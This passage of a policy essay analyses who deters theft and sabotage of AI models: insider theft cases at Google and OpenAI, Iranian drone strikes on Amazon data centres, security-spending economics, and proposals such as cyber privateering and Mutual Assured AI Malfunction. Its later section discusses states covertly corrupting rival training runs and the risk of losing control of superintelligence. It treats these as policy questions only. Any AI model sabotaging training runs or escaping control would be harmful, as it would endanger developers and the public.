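An employee in California is much easier to arrest than an officer in Beijing, but the employer still has to notice the theft. Google took a long time to notice Linwei Ding's. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, prosecutors said that he moved more than 14,000 files to his own account between May 2022 and May 2023, in a way that Google's monitoring missed. During that time he also became chief technology officer of a Chinese company. His plans began to fail in December 2023, shortly after he spoke at a large technology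 conference in China, so a more discreet thief might have gone undetected for longer.

After the jury's verdict, the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* said the thefts were for China's benefit. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that the engineer, Ding, intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

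Each espionage count carried up to 15 years in prison and each trade-secret count up to ten, so Ding's 12-month sentence was far below either maximum. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* mentions that both Ding and the Justice Department are appealing.

In late 2023 Ding applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's city government, with a plan to help China build internationally competitive computing power, according to China Money Network. Most people who apply to such programmes have probably stolen nothing, and there is no public evidence that Shanghai officials knew where Ding's designs came from. But when a government openly rewards useful knowledge, a thief can steal first and apply later without being recruited, which leaves prosecutors with no sponsor to charge and little evidence of what he intended.

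Until 2026, victims of trade-secret theft relied on lawsuits, prosecutions and their own security. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About* points out that these often fail when the people who benefit are abroad. The October sanctions on Ding's company and its investors were an improvement in that respect, but they came about three years after he founded the company and did not apply to any part of the Chinese state.

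OpenAI found its intruder's device much sooner. On 30 September 2026 it discovered a small recorder plugged into the back of a television in a restricted conference room. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the company used its own AI models to study the device and work out who had planted it, and told the FBI. It also put a camera in the room. The FBI said the camera showed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, checking behind the television.

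Police arrested Alfozan on 9 October. Prosecutors said he had a one-way ticket to fly to Saudi Arabia three days later, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. His trial is due to begin in January 2027.

The complaint does not accuse him of spying, but prosecutors told the court that he was often in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for an AI project, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They added that more serious charges might follow, but none had by late November. A defence motion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) said that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets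 or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over.

On 24 November the judge agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. He cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

Whatever the jury decides about Alfozan, the company and the police each did their part quickly, going from finding a device to making an arrest in nine days. If a thief reached their home country before being arrested, American prosecutors might charge someone they could not arrest, as they did with the officers of Unit 61398.

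Neither case has established that a foreign government was involved. A company's logs and cameras can show what an employee took, but rarely for whom. Intelligence agencies may know but be unwilling to disclose it in court. A foreign government that sponsored such a theft could therefore lose its agent and suffer no other penalty.

### Sabotage of a data centre

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates that belonged to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. A third site, in Bahrain, was damaged. Iran was firing at several Gulf states in response to American and Israeli strikes that had killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the day before, according to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*. The drone strikes disabled two of the three availability zones (groups of data centres) in Amazon's Emirates region, and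 banks, payment services and delivery apps lost service. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, a data-centre research body, which called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of that size.

Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that, according to Iran's Fars News Agency, Iran carried out the attack in Bahrain to identify the role of data centres in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The US military does use Amazon's cloud, including to run Anthropic's Claude. But Amazon said in a statement carried by Fortune (2026) that the drone in Bahrain had landed near the site, so Fars may have supplied the motive afterwards.

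Amazon reported the damage publicly but declined to comment on the Iranian claim. It could have done little to stop the drones. Data centres have fences, guards and cameras to keep out intruders on the ground, but much of their cooling and power equipment is outdoors, where a drone can hit it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that companies expanding in the Gulf might need missile defences.

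A cloud company can keep copies of its customers' data in several places, which makes any single site less worth attacking. Companies can manage this form of denial alone, but it failed many customers in the Emirates, where two zones went down together. Shooting down drones is normally a job for armed forces, so governments have to provide much of the denial against an air attack, as well as the punishment. Here the governments were those of the Emirates and Bahrain, and Amazon had no control over how they placed their defences.

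No government appears to have announced a penalty specifically for the strikes on Amazon. In May the US Department of State's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced sanctions on four organisations, in part for supplying satellite images that helped Iran attack American forces, but those sanctions concerned attacks on troops. It is not clear what further punishment would have achieved, because the United States was already at war with Iran and had helped to kill its leader. A threat to punish attacks on data centres would have added little to what Iran was already suffering. Iran went on to threaten other data centres in the region, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

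Norms give data centres limited protection too. A rule against attacking civilian infrastructure is less likely to restrain an enemy when the same company serves banks and the Pentagon. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, told Kahn he expects more physical and cyber attacks on data centres if they become hubs for military information.

Peacetime sabotage by an employee or a hacker would fit the usual division better, because the owner could guard against it and the police could look for the culprit.

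| Attack | Who can deny | Who can punish | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| State theft of weights | The developer; governments can limit the thief's chips | The developer's government | Theft by the most capable states, and use of the model on chips they already have |
| Copying by a foreign company | The developer | The government, mainly through sanctions | Copying that the government prefers not to punish, and purchases of old transcripts |
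| Theft by an insider | The employer | Police and courts, if they can arrest the thief; sanctions can reach some backers | Foreign sponsors, and thieves who leave in time |
| Sabotage of a data centre | The owner on the ground; armed forces in the air | Governments | Air attacks in wartime, when extra punishment adds little |

### Why companies spend too little on security

Developers could narrow some of these gaps by spending more on denial, but they often have no financial reason to spend as much as the country needs. Suppose a security measure costs $400 million and reduces the chance that someone steals a developer's weights by 5 percentage points. If a theft would cost the developer $5 billion in lost business, the measure saves it an expected $250 million, which is less than the measure costs. But the thief could also use the model against other companies or the armed forces. If the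 theft would cost the whole country $20 billion, including the developer's loss, the measure saves the country an expected $1 billion.

The measure is then worth $250 million to the developer (5 percent of $5 billion) and $1 billion to the country. A developer that considers only its own finances will not buy it, although the country would be $600 million better off if it did. The developer would need another $150 million to break even.

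Real developers may spend more than this suggests, because a theft would embarrass them and could lose them government contracts. The problem should also be smaller for distillation, which mainly hurts the developer by taking its customers. That may be why Anthropic moved quickly against copiers, even at some inconvenience to honest users. The problem should be worst for theft by a state, because the other victims of such a theft have no say in the developer's security budget.

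The country's benefit also depends on what the thief does next. If he can take an equally good model from another American company, some thefts will move elsewhere, as Zhipu moved on when Anthropic's safeguards frustrated it. If half the prevented thefts happen at a rival instead, the measure is worth only $500 million to the country, which still exceeds its cost. If more than 60 percent do, the country loses money. A measure that would be a good investment for the country if every developer took it may therefore be a poor one if only one company does.

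### Punishment as a bargaining chip

A government can also give up punishment in return for something else it wants. Washington dropped its plan to sanction China's Ministry of State Security during a trade truce, and delayed adding DeepSeek to the Entity List. Beijing bargains the same way. WilmerHale's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* (2026) reports that China suspended measures against five parties on its sanctions list after the two countries' leaders met in Busan in October 2025.

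Such trades may be good for the country, but the robbed company gets none of the benefit, and other thieves learn that punishment is negotiable.

Failing to punish identified attackers can greatly weaken deterrence. In the first section's example, the expected punishment had to exceed $550 million to deter the thief. If the government has a 50 percent chance of identifying him and always punishes those it identifies, the penalty has to exceed $1.1 billion. If it punishes only 40 percent of those it identifies, his chance of being punished falls to 20 percent and the penalty has to exceed $2.75 billion. Better attribution would not solve this problem, because the government has already identified the attackers it fails to punish.

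A developer's own defences are safer from this kind of bargaining, since diplomats cannot trade away a company's encryption. Limits on chip exports are also a form of denial, but they are more exposed because the government grants the export licences and can relax the limits in a trade deal.

### Retaliation against companies

When a government does punish, the other side may retaliate against companies. China has so far done so cautiously. According to WilmerHale, it added 39 parties to its sanctions list in 2025, down from 113 in 2024. Most of the parties listed since the law took effect are defence companies that sell nothing else in China, along with some human rights campaigners. Companies with no Chinese business have little to lose from such a listing.

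Anthropic would be in a similar position, because it does not sell Claude in China. But sanctions on its behalf could provoke retaliation against companies that had no part in the dispute over copying. A chip maker could lose sales to Chinese customers, and manufacturers could lose access to rare earths. Other American companies therefore have a reason to lobby against punishing the labs, even if they agree that the labs did wrong.

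Amazon suffered a more violent kind of retaliation. It had chosen to sell computing to the Pentagon and to build in the Gulf, so it was not quite a bystander, though it had not made the decision to bomb Iran. The banks and delivery companies that rented its servers had even less to do with the war. The American government had also encouraged investment in the region. President Trump's 2025 tour of the Gulf produced more than $2 trillion in pledges, including plans for a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi. A government that urges its companies to build in a dangerous place and then goes to war nearby has some responsibility for protecting them, but no public rule specifies how much.

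### AI companies outside the United States

Much of the present division depends on American law and power. The August 2026 programme admits only American companies and is meant to protect American interests. The law behind the October sanctions covers the theft of American trade secrets. Executive Order 13694 requires a significant threat to the security, foreign policy or economy of the United States, so the theft of a French developer's model might not qualify unless it also posed such a threat.

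A European developer can encrypt its weights and watch its staff just as an American one can. The European Union also legally requires adequate protection for the most capable models, so the law may strengthen denial more in Europe than in the United States.

Punishment is weaker in Europe. The EU can impose cyber sanctions only if all its member governments agree, so one with close ties to the thief's country can block them. A European company would also depend partly on the US government to limit the thief's computing power, because American export rules cover the most advanced AI chips. The US government would be unlikely to help if the thief were an American company or agency.

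Companies that publish their model weights, as many Chinese developers do, face no risk of those weights being stolen. Their unreleased models and training methods can still be stolen, and a foreign army can still bomb their data centres. Chinese developers would have to turn to their own government over such losses, and it has its own sanctions list and its own reasons to bargain.

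## Proposals for changing who deters attacks on AI

Most proposals for closing these gaps give governments more to do. Governments could promise in advance to punish theft and sabotage, or provide protection that companies cannot manage alone. Some writers would license companies to attack foreign hackers. A more radical proposal would have states deter one another from racing to build the most powerful AI by threatening to sabotage the projects, most of which belong to companies.

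### A public commitment to punish

Gekker and colleagues see no clear American declaratory policy for AI, meaning a public statement of how the government will respond to an attack. Because private companies own the leading models, a foreign government can reasonably guess that it would face few consequences for stealing one. The researchers want Washington to commit to a response before a serious theft instead of improvising afterwards.

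The researchers suggest two documents. A long, mostly classified plan would guide agencies' responses to different attacks, such as the theft of weights or the coercion of employees. A short public declaration, deliberately less specific, would warn foreign governments to expect consequences such as sanctions. The researchers think American agencies can usually identify a serious attacker but often struggle to prove it in public, so officials would also decide in advance how to act when the attacker disputes the evidence. Companies would still defend and the government would still punish, but a thief would have more reason to expect punishment, which raises q.

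The idea came first in importance among 68 candidate projects. The researchers interviewed five experts, then held a workshop for 14 people, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The participants rated each project from 1 to 5. Before averaging the ratings, the researchers converted them to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so that one 5 counted as much as ten 4s. The deterrence strategy scored 46.89. The runner-up, government sharing of threat intelligence with AI companies, scored 46.75. (A label above the detailed proposal ranks it tenth, but the tables of scores put it first.)

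This ranking is fragile. Participants could skip projects, and the published figures imply that only nine people rated the deterrence strategy, four of whom gave it a 5. If one of those four had given it a 4 instead, the strategy would have dropped to seventh place. Its average on the original scale was 4.0, compared with 4.3 for intelligence sharing. Participants also rated only a one-line description, because specialists wrote the detailed proposal later.

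The strategy did not reach the ten most cost-effective projects. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers counted the existing work on it. They then calculated

cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

A shared library of security guidance ranked first with a score of 2.29, although its importance score was only 8.75. The deterrence strategy scored 0.18. Its success depends on several departments and the intelligence agencies agreeing, and no office is yet responsible for getting them to agree.

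Irregular, whose staff also helped design the study, could profit from some of the recommendations. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. Neither disclosure mentions the deterrence strategy, and neither firm seems likely to make much money from a sanctions policy. But any AI developers at the workshop would have benefited from a government promise to punish people who steal from them.

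Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that a declaration could reveal which assets are valuable and vulnerable. This seems a minor problem, since they also say that foreign intelligence services already treat AI as a priority target.

It is harder to decide how precise the promise should be. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, writes in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that an explicit red line makes a threat more believable but also shows an enemy how far it can safely go. Leaders dislike binding themselves, and Mueller finds many recent cases in which American and Russian leaders did not carry out their threats. Gekker and colleagues would keep the details secret and the public wording loose, which would let officials choose a proportionate response but would also let them decide not to respond.

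The US government has already made a loose promise of this kind about distillation. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the administration had said by the beginning of May 2026 that it would help companies defend themselves and hold foreign copiers accountable. Lawfare doubted that this would deter Chinese labs. By Anthropic's count, large-scale copying continued over the next three months, and the government's failure to punish it makes its next promise less believable.

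Just Security argues that companies' technical defences will not deter the labs, so the government should make heavier use of the powers it has, including the Entity List, a new sanctions order and its lists of Chinese military companies. Anthropic's October figures suggest that this view of companies' defences is too pessimistic about distillation, though it may well be true of weight theft by a state. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warns that copiers with state approval might accept sanctions and keep copying.

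A government could make its promise to retaliate more believable by choosing punishments it would want to carry out anyway. Mueller points out that some retaliation is in the retaliating state's interest. For example, cutting off a thief's access to advanced chips also makes a stolen model less useful. Officials might still give up the limits in exchange for something else.

### Whether a promise would weaken private defences

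A company that expects the government to deter thieves may spend less on stopping them. Nobody appears to have tested whether AI companies would respond this way, but simple arithmetic shows how much it could matter.

Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a foreign state will try to steal its weights, and a theft would cost the developer $5 billion. A $400 million security measure would cut the chance that an attempt succeeds from 30 percent to 15 percent. The measure is worth buying because it saves an expected $600 million (0.8 × 0.15 × $5 billion), which is more than it costs.

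The government then promises to punish any theft, which halves the chance of an attempt to 40 percent. The measure now saves the developer only $300 million, less than its $400 million cost, so the developer cancels it. The chance of a successful theft is still 12 percent (40 percent of 30 percent, instead of 80 percent of 15 percent). The developer has saved money, and the government has taken on the risk of a confrontation without making a successful theft less likely.

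The result could be even worse if the foreign state learned that the developer had weaker defences, because it would expect to gain more from an attack. In the first section's example, doubling the thief's chance of success more than doubled the punishment needed to deter him. The government's threat might therefore have been enough to deter the state before the developer cut its spending, but not afterwards.

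The effect may be smaller in practice. Punishing the thief does not return the weights or compensate the developer, so the promise is much less like insurance than a government guarantee of bank deposits is. Companies also need security against criminals and dishonest employees, and threatening a foreign state with sanctions would do little to deter them.

The government could limit the problem by promising to respond only when the victim had met a security standard. Gekker and colleagues say that a deterrence policy should define companies' obligations as well as the government's. But the government might not keep to such a condition. If someone stole a dangerous model from a careless developer, the country would suffer most of the harm, and officials would want to punish the thief anyway. Obama responded on Sony's behalf even though the studio had neglected its security. A promise to punish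 the thief in every case would be more believable, and the government could penalise the careless company separately, for example by denying it public contracts.

### Government protection for company models

The government could make theft harder (denial) as well as threaten thieves (punishment). Mueller compares denial and punishment with a third way to discourage a state from attacking a rival's AI, which is to offer it something that makes restraint more attractive. He mainly discusses attacks meant to slow a rival down, but denial and punishment also apply to theft.

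Most protective measures threaten nobody, but the defender has to pay for them in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Mueller adds that even a very low chance of success may not discourage an attacker who would lose almost nothing by trying. In the attacker's inequality, a small p deters only when C is large enough. This is a particular problem with computer intrusions, which put none of the attacker's soldiers at risk.

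Threats can look cheaper because the United States already pays for powerful armed forces. But they are least convincing against limited or secret attacks, which are the kind a thief would choose. Retaliation in kind also might not deter a state that was behind in AI, because that state might accept damage to its own laboratories in exchange for damaging its rival's.

Positive incentives could include joint research, exchanges of technology or openness about what each side is building. These might reassure a government that fears a rival's AI, but a government that steals because it wants the technology would have much less reason to stop. Shared technology could also help it attack. Mueller notes that states are slow to trust a rival's good intentions.

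In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and firms that would agree on ways to tell military AI from civilian AI, such as separate hardware or watermarks. Firms might join to win government business or avoid exclusion from large markets. The cartel could reduce suspicion between states, but it would not by itself protect model weights.

Gekker and colleagues favour government protection as well as a deterrence strategy. They estimate AI developers could use their own money to reach RAND's SL3 within about a year and SL4 within two or three. SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable states, would take at least five years even with the government's help. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories guard nuclear secrets, could provide secure computing sites. Government hackers could test developers' defences with methods that private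 testers lack.

Five years is a long time when Anthropic thinks its models might automate the work of large research teams by early 2027. But the government could start sharing intelligence and testing defences long before it finished building secure sites. The Center for Data Innovation says American law provides no systematic way to share intelligence with AI companies that foreign copiers are targeting. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, argues that companies probably cannot close the gaps in enforcement against copying by themselves.

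A government can share secrets with a company only if people there are allowed to receive them. Gekker and colleagues propose adapting the government's security clearances, which can involve checks on an applicant's finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use and mental health treatment. The checks would need to be repeated after hiring. Linwei Ding became an officer of a Chinese company while working at Google, so an investigation when Google hired him would have missed it. But intrusive checks could drive away talented researchers, and Gekker and colleagues warn against making them too restrictive.

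Subsidizing a company's security also benefits the country, possibly by much more than the subsidy costs, as in the previous section's example. That benefit can justify subsidies even for some of the world's richest companies, though taxpayers might reasonably object. But the government should not pay for protection that the company would have bought anyway, and it will find that hard to judge because only the company knows its own plans.

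Gekker and colleagues also suggest minimum security requirements for every laboratory, which would reduce the need for subsidies. If the government subsidizes only one company, thieves may move to a less protected rival, and requirements that cover every laboratory would address this problem. Smaller developers would find the requirements hardest to afford, so the government might still need to help them.

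### Authorised companies against AI thieves

Nobody appears to have argued publicly since August 2026 for or against companies in the new American programme going after people who steal AI. Some of the more general debate about private attacks on hackers applies.

The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *A Case for Cyber Privateering* proposes licensing "cyber corsairs" to help the US Treasury seize money from criminals whom other countries are unlikely to extradite. The corsairs could keep a share of the money. According to the article, this would cost far less than current methods and relieve banks and government agencies of some of the work.

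The idea suits stolen money much better than stolen AI. A company can return money to its owner, but it cannot be sure of deleting every copy of a model. If corsairs earned a share of what they seized, they would also prefer to target rich gangs rather than spies. And if a developer hired a company to break into a thief's server, that company might find the model's weights there and be able to copy them itself.

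SecDev's *Outsourcing Cyber War*, written before the August memorandum, calls private hacking back dangerous and notes that Russia's nuclear doctrine lists cyberattacks on critical infrastructure among possible triggers for a nuclear response. Wiping a gang's rented server is very unlikely to provoke one, but breaking into a foreign intelligence service to find stolen weights would be much riskier. The programme forbids such targets and requires official approval for every operation, which answers part of the objection. If the government wanted to attack an intelligence service, Cyber Command would be better suited to the job than a contractor.

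Companies might be most useful against the resellers who open false accounts for labs that copy AI models. Resellers who use stolen payment cards are private criminals, so they fit the programme's definition of a target better than Alibaba does. A company could enter their systems to find out which labs were buying and whether those labs knew about the fraud. That evidence would help the US government sanction the labs, and collecting it would do less damage than wiping servers. But the labs could find other resellers.

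### Threatening to sabotage rival projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from a different danger, superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now heads AI at Meta. They argue that a state that built superintelligence might dominate the others, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rival states would see either possibility as a threat to their survival, they argue, and would not wait for the project to succeed.

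*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence between states called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that made a bid for dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly corrupting a training run or, at the extreme, by destroying a data centre. This is closer to denial than to punishment, because the sabotage would make the bid fail. The paper combines MAIM with measures to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to keep the United States competitive.

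MAIM would leave private laboratories exposed to threats between states. Companies own the leading American projects, so a Chinese threat would fall on their engineers and buildings. Their own government might have accepted that threat as part of a stable balance with China. Accepting it would conflict with Gekker and colleagues' proposed declaration, which would cover sabotage as well as theft. Washington could hardly promise to punish anyone who sabotages an American laboratory while accepting that China may do so if the laboratory gets too far ahead.

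It would also conflict with better security, because MAIM requires each side to be able to reach the other's projects, while a company has good reason to keep intruders out. Many measures that protect weights, such as restricted access and isolated networks, also make sabotage harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Mueller adds that American AI is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs to several private firms, so deliberately leaving it vulnerable would be difficult.

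Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, does not find the threat believable. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It is also unclear when a project becomes dangerous enough to attack, and a state that reached superintelligence quickly might be able to block the attack. His objection is weaker for data centres abroad. Iran had no trouble hitting Amazon's sites in the Gulf, although it was already at war.

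AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that states would find it hard to observe each other's progress. Even good intelligence could produce many false alarms. Suppose that one project in 50 is dangerous, and that a spy agency flags 90 percent of the dangerous projects but also 5 percent of the harmless ones. Among 1,000 projects, it would raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. A state that attacked after every alarm would hit a harmless project nearly three-quarters of the time, but if it waited for certainty it might act too late.

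The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, raises a related problem. Its paper *Refining MAIM* identifies two key assumptions, that states can watch for a particular level of progress and that stopping a project there would prevent superhuman AI. MIRI does not object to force in principle. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued in 2023 for an international ban on frontier development that participating countries would be willing to enforce with airstrikes. Under a ban, however, those countries would at least have agreed on what was forbidden.

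In reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a superpower would not stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. The superpower would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone endorsed the idea, so the paper favors agreeing on measures that make such threats less dangerous. If this prediction is right, the argument is a serious one, because a state that knew what would provoke its rivals to sabotage could at least avoid doing it by accident.

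But little evidence supports the prediction so far. According to Mazarr, American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay ahead, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, in many small steps, with no single moment that would justify a war. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even a large lead in AI would let a state safely invade a rival with nuclear weapons. If governments agree with him, they will have less reason to attack a rival's laboratories in a panic.

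Mazarr also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to destroy the other's weapons in a first strike, so both could always retaliate. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI. He also proposes dispersing, hiding and duplicating equipment to make attacks harder. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on making American AI resilient enough to survive an attack.

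These alternatives fit much better with companies' interest in protecting themselves, but they still cost money. A spare data centre for use after an attack earns little in peacetime, so companies are unlikely to build enough unless the government pays for or requires them.
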